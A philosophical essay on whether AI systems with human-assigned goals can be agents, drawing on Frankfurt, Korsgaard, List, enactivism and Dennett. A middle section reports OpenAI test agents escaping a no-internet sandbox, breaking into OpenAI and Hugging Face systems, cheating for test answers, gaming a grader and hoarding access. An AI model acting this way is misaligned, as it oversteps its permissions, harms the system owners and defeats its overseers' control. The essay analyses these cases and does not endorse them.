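A traveller locked in a room without a telephone still wants to get home, and nobody had to type that wish into her. The train-booking system tries to get her to Pune only because she asked, and it would have tried just as hard to get her to Nagpur. Some writers conclude that such a system is not an agent at all, however well it plans. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

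1. An agent originates its own ends, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake.
2. A machine's ends come from the people who build and use it.
3. The subgoals it works out for itself, such as finding a seat, have no point apart from those ends.
4. A machine is therefore an instrument of those people, not an agent.

Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre defended a version of this at the symposium that Facal records. He held that agency requires interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, and that AI systems have the first two but pursue goals that people assign. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because they work within objectives that people specified beforehand. They add that language models can't learn from what happens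 to them in use. Engineers may change that, and Downes (2026) quotes a proposal for agents that keep updating their own networks after release. But a system that kept learning could still be pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

Whether a machine can be an agent if people set its goals depends largely on what it takes to originate an end. A newborn wants milk and warmth because such wants kept her ancestors alive, and her parents and teachers later give her many more. If she then chooses some ends for herself, she needs a standard to choose by. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that this leads to a regress, because to have chosen that standard she would have needed an earlier one, and so on back to her birth. He concluded that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. If agents had to originate their ends in this strict sense, people wouldn't be agents either.

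It also isn't obvious that an instrument can't be an agent. Breeders selected a sheepdog's instincts for their own purposes, and the shepherd decides each morning which field it will clear. The dog is the shepherd's instrument, but it still acts. A defender of the argument could answer that the dog has other ends, such as chasing rabbits, and may abandon the sheep for them, while the booking system has no other ends. On this more plausible version of the argument, an agent may receive ends from elsewhere but must also have some of its own. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes an end one's own.

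### Endorsing one's desires

Frankfurt gave the best-known account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). An unwilling addict wants a drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last desire, about which desire should move him, a second-order volition. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires prevails. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and thought that very young children and all nonhuman animals were wantons too.

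Suppose a woman's parents raised her to want to be a doctor. If she now wants this desire to guide her life, Frankfurt counts it as her own, no matter how she came to have it or endorse it. By this standard, a machine that endorsed the goals its developers had trained into it would have goals of its own.

It is less clear what would count as a machine endorsing something. Suppose a coding agent tends to make tests pass however it can, even by faking the result. A developer adds a component that checks each planned edit and blocks those that would fake a result. The system now has a state that determines which of its tendencies prevails, but so does a heating system with an economy mode that overrides the thermostat. Gary Watson raised a similar problem about people in 1975. A second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it, rather than any of the others, should count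 as what the person really wants.

A machine without second-order volitions might still act, as Frankfurt's wantons and his spider do. His 1971 account concerns what it takes to be a person with a free will, which is much closer to self-government than to agency in general.

Formosa and colleagues think that endorsing one's values is not enough for self-government, even in people. A woman whose community has taught her since childhood that she exists to obey may sincerely endorse obeying. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people raised this way, because developers impose values on the systems through training and feedback, and the systems can't critically revise those values. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The woman may not govern herself, but she still makes plans, keeps secrets and cooks dinner, so she has some agency.

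Their case against basic agency therefore depends on the contrast with the bacterium. But natural selection gave the bacterium its goal of survival, much as training gives a network its goals. They could reply that survival is still the bacterium's own goal because pursuing it keeps the bacterium alive, but that reply depends on the bacterium being a living thing, not on who set its goal.

### Becoming one agent

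The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard doesn't require agents to originate their goals either. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that an action must belong to the agent as a whole, not to some force at work inside her. People can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. When someone answers by a principle she would also accept in other cases, she makes a single agent out of her competing impulses, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.

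Much of what a person unifies in this way comes from outside them. A woman may have become a nurse only because the nearest college taught nursing. But when she gets up at five because her patients need her, she treats being a nurse as a source of reasons, and Korsgaard would say this makes the action hers. Korsgaard thinks animals act too, since their instincts give their behaviour a unity they didn't choose.

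On this account, whether a machine's goals are unified matters more than who supplied them. The booking system faces conflicts, such as when the traveller wants the fastest train, the developer has set a spending limit, and a web page displays an instruction for every visitor to add insurance. If the system resolved such conflicts by the same principles across thousands of bookings, including ones nobody had foreseen, it would have some of the unity that Korsgaard describes.

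The same model can play an honest clerk in one conversation and a swindler in the next, depending on how the text begins. Few people change their principles so easily. This inconsistency seems a better reason to doubt that a machine governs itself than the fact that people set its goals. It may be temporary, though, since developers train models to keep to one character, and the models in the ANIMASK experiment already kept some of their own caution when playing other roles.

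### Values that somebody implanted

Philosophers have strongly disputed Frankfurt's claim that the history of a desire doesn't matter. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, because she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth values other things more and works less. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work, reflects on that desire and wholeheartedly approves of it.

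Beth now endorses her desires just as Ann does, but most people think that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, at least not yet. Mele says this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. She already had values she could have used to judge the new ones, but the brainwashers gave her no chance to do so.

Training a new network is different because there are no earlier values to bypass. It is more like the early upbringing of a child, who can't yet judge what her parents teach her. A case closer to Beth's would be a company retraining a finished model overnight to recommend the company's own trains. If the model had any values of its own, the company would have bypassed them. So Mele's explanation gives a reason to object to some changes to a machine, but it doesn't rule out that goals from the machine's original training are its own.

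Derk Pereboom used a series of four cases to argue that an ordinary upbringing leaves a person no more responsible than manipulation does. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets conditions like Frankfurt's. In the first, neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not in the other, and concludes that he is responsible in none of them. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction: if the ordinary Plum is responsible, perhaps the programmed one is too.

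Anyone who thinks a machine can't govern itself if people set its values has to say where to draw the line in this series. One possible answer is that a developer builds a machine to serve the developer's purposes, whereas evolution and physics have no purposes. But some parents have a child to take over the farm, and raise him to want it. If he comes to want it, the parents' plan may make us uneasy, but his farming is as much his own action as that of a neighbour who took it up by chance.

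Pereboom's argument is about responsibility, and Plum clearly acts in nearly all of his cases. The exception is the case in which the neuroscientists control Plum from moment to moment. Critics objected that this Plum is hardly an agent, and Pereboom later revised the case so that the neuroscientists intervene less. Continuous control therefore seems to threaten agency more than a history of being shaped does. If a person secretly typed every command for the booking system, that person would have booked the seat. But the traveller who types "Pune by ten" and goes back to work leaves the system to determine every later step.

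### Holding machines and people to the same standard

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who also spoke at the symposium, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whom biology and socialisation continue to shape. According to Facal, he distinguished three levels of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to assess and revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. On this scheme, people setting a machine's goals doesn't exclude it from any level. But a machine that could never revise those goals would not reach the level of an adult human.

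People and machines still differ when held to the same standard. A man raised to take over the family shop can decide at thirty to teach instead and stick with it, whereas a model that drops a goal through its own reasoning in one conversation has the same goal again in the next, unless the scaffold saves notes or its developers retrain it.

Russell and Norvig define autonomy as independence from the designer's knowledge. AlphaZero has a great deal of autonomy in this sense, but it can't come to prefer drawing to winning, because its designers fixed what counts as success. This kind of autonomy therefore doesn't answer the argument from assigned goals, since a defender of that argument can accept that a machine can find its own means to an end.

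In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) replies more directly. In his view, anything has free will if it meets three conditions: it is an intentional agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and it has causal control, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does. He does not require control over one's own formation, because nobody has that. A judge deciding whether a defendant signed a contract freely asks whether the defendant was sleepwalking or acting under compulsion, not whether he chose his own character.

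List thinks we should decide whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume it does to explain its behaviour well. He follows Dennett here, but treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things fall, but they don't think gravity is just a useful way of talking.

The booking system can illustrate all three conditions. We explain why it booked the 18:10 by citing its goal and its information that the 17:10 was full. Those two facts alone leave open whether it will book the later train or look for a bus, even if a complete description of its circuits would leave only one possibility. For List, the alternatives that matter are the ones left open when we describe the system by its goals and information. Causal control also requires that the system would not have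 booked the later train without the information about the 17:10, and that it would have booked it with that information in other similar circumstances. Engineers can test both requirements by editing the log.

List denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because explaining them as mechanisms is at least as simple as explaining them as agents. The chess computer he describes checks every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Excluding a program such as AlphaZero is harder to defend, since nobody can work out its moves by following its millions of learned numbers. List says a system may count as a choosing agent if it is so complex that explaining it any other way is practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends partly on our abilities. If researchers learned to explain a network's every output mechanically, it would be odd for the network to lose its free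 will as a result. List could answer that only our evidence would have changed, but he would then need another reason to exclude the simple chess computer.

List also considers the objection that AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should therefore see their agency as part of a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. List compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that some could have tasks lasting months, like a drone that patrols a coastline and has to respond to threats nobody defined in advance. A company may likewise seem to be a puppet, since its founders write its purposes and its employees carry them out, but List agrees with Kendy Hess that a well-organised company acts for reasons of its own.

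List's conditions are weak in one important respect, since Beth meets all of them on the morning after her brainwashing. List could accept this and say that the dean wronged her during the night, but that she now chooses freely to work. Those who think she has lost something will want a further condition on where her values came from. The argument from assigned goals doesn't include a condition that rules out values acquired through brainwashing without also ruling out those acquired in childhood.

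### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI systems went much further than anyone had asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several of the company's models could attack software. The running copies of the models, which OpenAI calls agents, were supposed to work without internet access. They got around this restriction, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that the agents were mainly looking for the answers to their test, and that no human directed these actions.

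The sociologist Enrique Fernández-Macías sees no agency in this. In his Social Europe article *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, he points out that the systems stayed focused on their assigned tasks, even though many of them were impossible as instructed. He thinks real agents would have questioned the tasks, and would have broken out to be free. In an earlier paper, *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026), he defined agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposed testing for it by asking whether something can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.

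One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* treats the same events as the most important evidence that AI no longer always waits for people to decide what it should do. It defines agency as "the initiative to act", so the disagreement is mostly about the definition rather than what the systems did.

The incident was only partly a case of obedience. The task was to find and use a weakness in a particular program. According to OpenAI, most of the copies had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They believed that a grader would also check how they had found it, so many kept going for days. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, and the extra work didn't improve their scores. If they were obeying anything, it wasn't the instructions or the wishes of the people running the test, who wanted to measure the models' abilities and could learn little from stolen answers.

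Fernández-Macías could reply that passing the test was the assigned goal and that the systems merely misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it. But OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, which had reinforced it. Nobody meant to give the models the goal of satisfying graders by any means. Their tendencies developed from the rewards people chose. In the same way, evolution favoured ancestors who liked sugar because sugar kept them alive, but someone eating dessert isn't trying to survive. A machine's ends can come from its makers without being ends its makers had or wanted it to have.

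The incident also casts some doubt on the premise that a machine's subgoals are only means to its assigned ends. OpenAI reports that some copies stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began collecting access and information for the group. Similarly, a person might start saving for retirement and end up saving for its own sake. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes partly from the models' written reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour, and because a copy may have expected the group's gains to help it later.

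### Is refusal a test of agency?

Some of the copies refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical," and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. By Fernández-Macías's test, these refusals look like evidence of agency. For him, what matters is the ability to refuse, whether or not it is used, and a single refusal is enough to show that ability.

Fernández-Macías dismisses the refusals as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But the copies had seen different messages and were at different points in their work, so we would expect some variation even if they were responding to reasons. People's choices also vary with circumstances, and this doesn't mean that those who refuse have no values. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of participants obeyed orders to give what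 they thought were dangerous electric shocks when the experimenter was in the room, but only about a fifth did when he gave the orders by telephone.

The comparison isn't perfect, since Milgram tested each person only once, whereas engineers can rerun a model from the same point. Rerunning also lets them check Fernández-Macías's explanation. Suppose researchers return 100 copies to the moment before the break-in, and 20 refuse. They then change one message so that the owner of the other system has given permission, and none of another 100 refuse. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million such experiments. The copies would still be unreliable, but their refusals would depend on whether the owner had consented, as a person's might.

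OpenAI's findings suggest that the models' scruples were real but easily overcome. One copy paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but carried on after another copy posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models would compromise infrastructure in such a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A person with firm principles would probably be less sensitive to the wording of her instructions, although she too might do things she would never do at work if she thought she was in an exercise.

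A deeper problem is that the test requires a refusal to come from the system's own values. Without that requirement, the test would be far too easy, since even a ticket machine that returns a torn banknote would pass. But the requirement means we have to know whether a system has values of its own before we can tell whether its refusal counts. The two sides disagree about that, so the test can't help settle whether machines are agents.

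*The Architectural Gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the ability to refuse comes with competence. According to the post, a system that can drive safely in traffic must notice when following its route would conflict with staying on the road, so it can also notice when an instruction would, and act differently. This seems right about the ability, but a car that refuses to drive into a truck still applies a standard that its designers gave it. Fernández-Macías would say that it is obeying them instead of the passenger.

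If he is right about that, no machine could ever pass. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, so he could explain their future refusals as more obedience to OpenAI. But a girl may refuse to get into a stranger's car because her parents taught her to, and she is still the one who refuses.

Refusals may be more useful as evidence of how firmly a system keeps to a standard when its task and other systems push against it. The copies that declined did better by this measure than the one that waited for a go-ahead. All the copies had the same makers and the same kind of task, so having goals set by people can't explain why some refused and others joined in.

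## Must an agent be alive?

Formosa and colleagues credit a bacterium with a basic agency that language models lack, even though it can't refuse a task or reflect on its desires. A common reason for this view is that a bacterium keeps itself alive through its own actions. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned this reason into a definition in *Defining Agency*. They noticed that most existing definitions describe a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. They concluded that an agent must be an individual, be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own.

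### The three conditions

An agent has to set its own boundary with its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form one "workplace" only because an observer groups them together. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, we would need to explain what makes the observer an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call a robot one thing only because its parts are joined together and its designer finds it useful to treat them as a unit.

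It is harder to define what makes a system the source of an interaction. Using one's own energy can't be the test, since a gliding bird uses hardly any. A woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it also move in much the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues look for the difference in what changed the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they affect each other:

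dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These equations treat the system and the environment alike. An agent breaks the symmetry because its own state also changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T:

Δp = H_T(S)

For the diver, p might be whether the ground is holding her up. Her leg muscles change p, and gravity then pulls her down. If somebody pushes her, p also changes, but nothing in S causes the change. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to count as a condition, so the equations alone aren't enough to identify actions.

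The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because they don't answer to any norm of hers. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an animal can fail to find food. This table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
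|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thin tails called flagella. It swims roughly straight when they all turn one way, and tumbles and sets off in a new direction when some turn the other way. It compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds at a time towards the sugar and 1 second at a time away from it. It then gets 10 micrometres closer with every pair of runs, although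 it registers only whether the concentration is rising or falling.

The sugar powers the reactions that build the bacterium's membrane, its proteins and the flagella themselves. These parts keep breaking down, so without food the bacterium eventually falls apart. The shortage is bad for the bacterium even if a doctor trying to kill it is glad when the sugar runs out.

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis for this kind of self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts. Those parts carry out the processes and set the network apart as a unit. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts such a system with a car factory, which makes cars rather than more factories. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell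 produces itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in the right internal fluid. The membrane, which is made of these proteins and fats, maintains that fluid by controlling what enters and leaves.

This circle is supposed to explain where the norm comes from. Unlike a stone, a cell must keep rebuilding itself to go on existing, so what happens to it can help or harm it. Maturana and Varela originally denied that living things have purposes. According to Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Varela and Andreas Weber, inspired by the philosopher Hans Jonas, reinterpreted autopoiesis in terms of purposes in 2002. Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how later writers in this tradition define value and norms.

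The fact that a system would end without something doesn't obviously mean that it ought to get it. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out when the wax is gone, but few people would say that the flame has failed. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, consider the 2009 account too permissive for a similar reason, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. Its defenders can answer that a flame does nothing different when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when sugar runs low. Ezequiel Di Paolo calls this ability adaptivity. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Di Paolo thinks a system could produce itself without being adaptive, and would then not be an agent. A thermostat adjusts what it does, but its adjustments don't keep it in existence. The account therefore needs both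 self-production and regulation to exclude the flame and the thermostat.

Real bacteria complicate the example. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. This supports the account in one way, because swimming towards those chemicals is a mistake by the standard of the bacterium's own metabolism, so the norm isn't just whatever the bacterium tends to do. But it also suggests that the bacterium can steer independently of feeding. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the swimming in their example depends on metabolism, and they leave open how to treat mechanisms that work separately from the rest of the organism, such as reflexes.

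### Applying the account to machines

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models. A model doesn't produce or repair itself, and it isn't clear whether the individual would be the network, the text it is processing or the hardware. People define the error that its training reduces, and the model is in no danger if it fails. It comes closest to meeting the condition that an agent be the source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself. They accept that memory and tools can make a model more the source of its interactions, but they don't think this is enough for agency.

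Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that models never realise their mistakes unless prompted, but coding agents now routinely correct themselves. Their main point still holds, because a coding agent that never fixes the login test is no more likely to fall apart than one that does.

Barandiaran and Almendros call what a model does an "operation", a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end. A clerk who books a seat performs an action, while the booking system carries out an operation with the same result. Barandiaran and Almendros also describe the model as a "library-that-talks", because it makes a vast body of human writing available in conversation. Barandiaran's 2026 description, "intelligence without agency", reverses Luciano Floridi's description of such systems as "agency without intelligence". The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound,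 since Floridi requires only that an agent be able to do things without outside control.

Jaeger would drop the term "AI agent" and call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry". He argues partly that an algorithm's goals come from people, and partly that computers separate software from hardware. Someone can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works. In a cell, by contrast, genes specify the enzymes needed to read and copy those genes. Jaeger thinks putting an algorithm in a robot doesn't change this, because engineers still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules for using them. Laboratories can freeze bacteria for years and then revive them, which weakens the point about storage. But a revived bacterium has to start feeding again to stay alive, whereas a reloaded program doesn't have to do anything to preserve itself.

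Jaeger also expected algorithms to affect the world only through people for the foreseeable future. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this forecast was wrong. It also shows that a system can be dangerous whether or not it meets his definition of agency, though it doesn't refute that definition.

### Natural and artificial purposes

Aristotle made a similar distinction between natural things and artefacts. He wrote that if someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sprouted, a tree would come up, not another bed. At the symposium that Facal records, Marion Korosec-Serfaty used this distinction to argue that natural beings have a source of purpose within them, while artefacts, including present AI systems, get their purposes from outside.

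López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that a user or designer gives a hammer its function, whereas the parts of an organism have functions because they help to maintain the whole. But they don't think this contrast can separate every organism from every possible machine. A thing can also have both kinds of purpose. A company may engineer bacteria to produce insulin, but sugar is still good for those bacteria. So to show that a machine isn't an agent, the Aristotelian argument has to show that the machine has no purposes of its own, which requires something like the 2009 account.

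### Why should self-maintenance matter?

Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the view with someone who takes an umbrella because she has read that it will rain and knows that umbrellas keep people dry. To a functionalist, it matters that this inference controls what she does, but not how her body replaces its cells. A patient who depends on machines to pump and clean her blood still acts when she signs a form.

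Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Like a metabolism, a network of habits can maintain itself, and their followers call this sensorimotor autonomy. Someone who plays the violin every evening keeps up both her skill and her wish to play, and both may fade if she stops. Her playing can therefore go well or badly by a standard that comes from her being a violinist, not from her metabolism.

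Habits also help answer the objection that organisms often act against their own survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives, as when a honeybee dies from stinging an intruder but protects the hive. That explains why bees evolved to sting, but the norm was supposed to come from how the individual bee maintains itself now. Sensorimotor autonomy better explains a hunger striker, who harms her body to stay true to commitments that have become part of who she is.

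But if habits can supply the norm, a machine might acquire its own norm too. Clémence Bergerot argued at the symposium that reinforcement learning already produces rudimentary identity, influence on the environment and goal-directedness. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise points out that rewards let a system assess how well it is doing over a whole course of action. Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept a reward function fixed from outside as the system's own norm, but they see robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour as a promising way to study agency.

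### Machines that have to earn their keep

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give language models something to lose. They ran six systems on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with memory, tools and a monthly budget. Every call to the language model drew on the budget, and running out counted as death. At first, one system woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its description of itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up". *OpenLife* also reports that the systems moved from mass posting to building relationships, and earned their first outside income.

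The researchers don't claim to have created artificial life, and they call ordinary coding agents automation. People created accounts for the researchers' own systems, repaired failures and changed the software during the run. The researchers had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The larger problem is that running out of money was fatal only because the researchers had decided it would be. The language model would still exist, and they could restart the system with a new budget. A zoo animal also depends on people for food, but it uses the food to rebuild its own body.

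A system that had to repair its own hardware and obtain its own electricity would be a much harder case. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts the strict view that autonomy requires metabolic self-production with a more permissive view that allows synthetic forms of self-maintenance. The 2009 definition is closer to the permissive view. It requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, but the processes don't have to be chemical.

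### Groups and people with machines

Tomczyk argues that some agents aren't alive as wholes. One of her examples is a person who uses a smartphone or computer so closely that the two solve a problem as a single system. On this view, the traveller and her booking software could together be an agent even if the software alone is not. But they probably don't form an individual in the 2009 sense. If she closes the app, she goes on living and the software is unchanged, so neither depends on the other to keep going.

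Groups are better candidates. A choir's concerts pay for its rehearsal room and attract new singers, and its rehearsals make the next concert possible. If these activities stop, the choir breaks up. John Mingers objects that groups don't produce their members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of a group, with each communication leading to others. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from people. Tomczyk accepts that living people make it possible for all her examples to meet the conditions. Her argument therefore shows at most that an agent can have living parts without being alive itself, and leaves open whether an agent could have no living parts.

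### The bacterium and the theorem prover

If this account is right, a bacterium acts when it swims towards sugar, but a system that proves a difficult theorem does not, however much mathematics it knows. Jaeger says algorithms outperform people at intricate proofs, among other tasks, but doesn't think this brings them any closer to agency. On Butlin's account, by contrast, a theorem prover is an agent if it has learned to take steps for the sake of later ones, while a bacterium that inherited its way of swimming and never learns is not an agent.

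Suppose a mathematician and a machine both try a lemma, find that it fails and go back to an earlier step. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that only the mathematician acts, because her work helps to sustain her identity as a mathematician. That may explain why the proof matters to her. But if she had lost all interest in mathematics and was working only to pass the time, she would still be acting when she tried the lemma. Their account is therefore more convincing about why outcomes can be good or bad for an agent than about what makes something an action.

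## How can one tell whether, and how far, a machine is an agent?

Anyone who sees the mathematician's lemma fail can predict what she will do next without knowing why she does mathematics. She wants a proof and now believes that this lemma won't give her one, so she will probably look for another lemma. We can predict what the machine will do in the same way. Dennett thought that if such predictions succeed reliably, over a wide range of situations, the machine has beliefs and desires in the only sense in which anything has them.

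### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. When we take the physical stance, we calculate its behavior from its parts and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we rely on what its makers built it to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without opening it to see how it works. Neither stance is much use to someone playing against a good chess program. She can predict its moves better by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen.

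The intentional stance also works for a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing it is at 18. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett joked that we could even say a lectern wants to stay where it is. But this adds nothing to what we already knew about lecterns, whereas attributing desires to a chess program helps its opponent anticipate its moves.

The obvious worry is that agency becomes a matter of convenience. An engineer who understands a thermostat's switch does not need to mention its desires, but a child might find it helpful to do so, and it would be odd if the thermostat were an agent for the child and not for the engineer. List shares this worry, so he treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency.

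Dennett answered that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and finds the human's success miraculous. If the husband's usual road is closed, the human's prediction will still be right, although the particles will take different paths. Dung, who adopts Dennett's criterion for the simplest kind of goal, also considers such patterns objective.

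This answers the charge of mere convenience well, but patterns can be strong or weak. The thermostat's pattern consists of only one desire and two possible beliefs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI safety researchers, concludes that we should stop debating whether a system will "be an agent" and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one.

### When is resemblance evidence?

Anandi Hattiangadi thinks this approach relies too much on behaviour. According to Facal, she argued at the 2026 symposium that language models are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in human language. In her view, they would therefore resemble agents whether or not they had beliefs or desires, so the resemblance is not evidence of either. She accepts that people naturally interpret behaviour in terms of intentions. She thinks the more immediate danger is that people will treat machines as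 agents and trust them for the wrong reasons.

Hattiangadi's argument is strongest for what models write about themselves. Something is evidence of a desire only if it is more likely when the desire exists than when it doesn't. A model trained on human conversation would probably write "I'd love to help" either way, so the sentence is very weak evidence of a desire to help. But if the railway's website broke in a way that no training text describes, and the booking system found a way round the fault, then another when the first stopped working, copying would be a much weaker explanation. She could reply that the system had only recombined patterns in new ways, but she would then have to explain what a belief is, beyond a state that lets a system do such things.

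*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) starts from the opposite presumption. It argues that our ordinary habit of ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires gives us some reason to ascribe them to language models, though further evidence could overturn that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness, which is more demanding to ascribe.

Others look for beliefs inside the models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key requirements of several philosophical theories of representation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile to settle the matter without behavioural evidence. This seems right, since an engineer who finds a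 pattern of activity that correlates with "the train is full" still has to show that the pattern affects what the system books.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A company that sets its prices to make a profit passes this test, because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

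Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

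| Mouse ends up where it meant to go | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The mouse passes the test if it switches sides when the better side changes, once it has had time to learn about each change. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese.

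Kenton and colleagues test whether a thermostat is an agent by imagining that its heater is replaced with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the device on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

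They judge most products of reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy usually isn't one, because it no longer changes. Butlin, by contrast, thinks a trained network remains an agent.

Language models complicate this verdict. A model's learned parameters stay fixed while it books a train, but it can respond to new information that it reads. If a notice on the railway's website explains that the "Book" button currently cancels bookings, the system may well stop clicking it. One could say that the system has adapted its policy, or that the same policy has received a new input. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if somebody told them what had changed, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to the booking system.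 An engineer could change what a command does in a copy of the website, document the change, and check whether the system's choices change as its goal requires.

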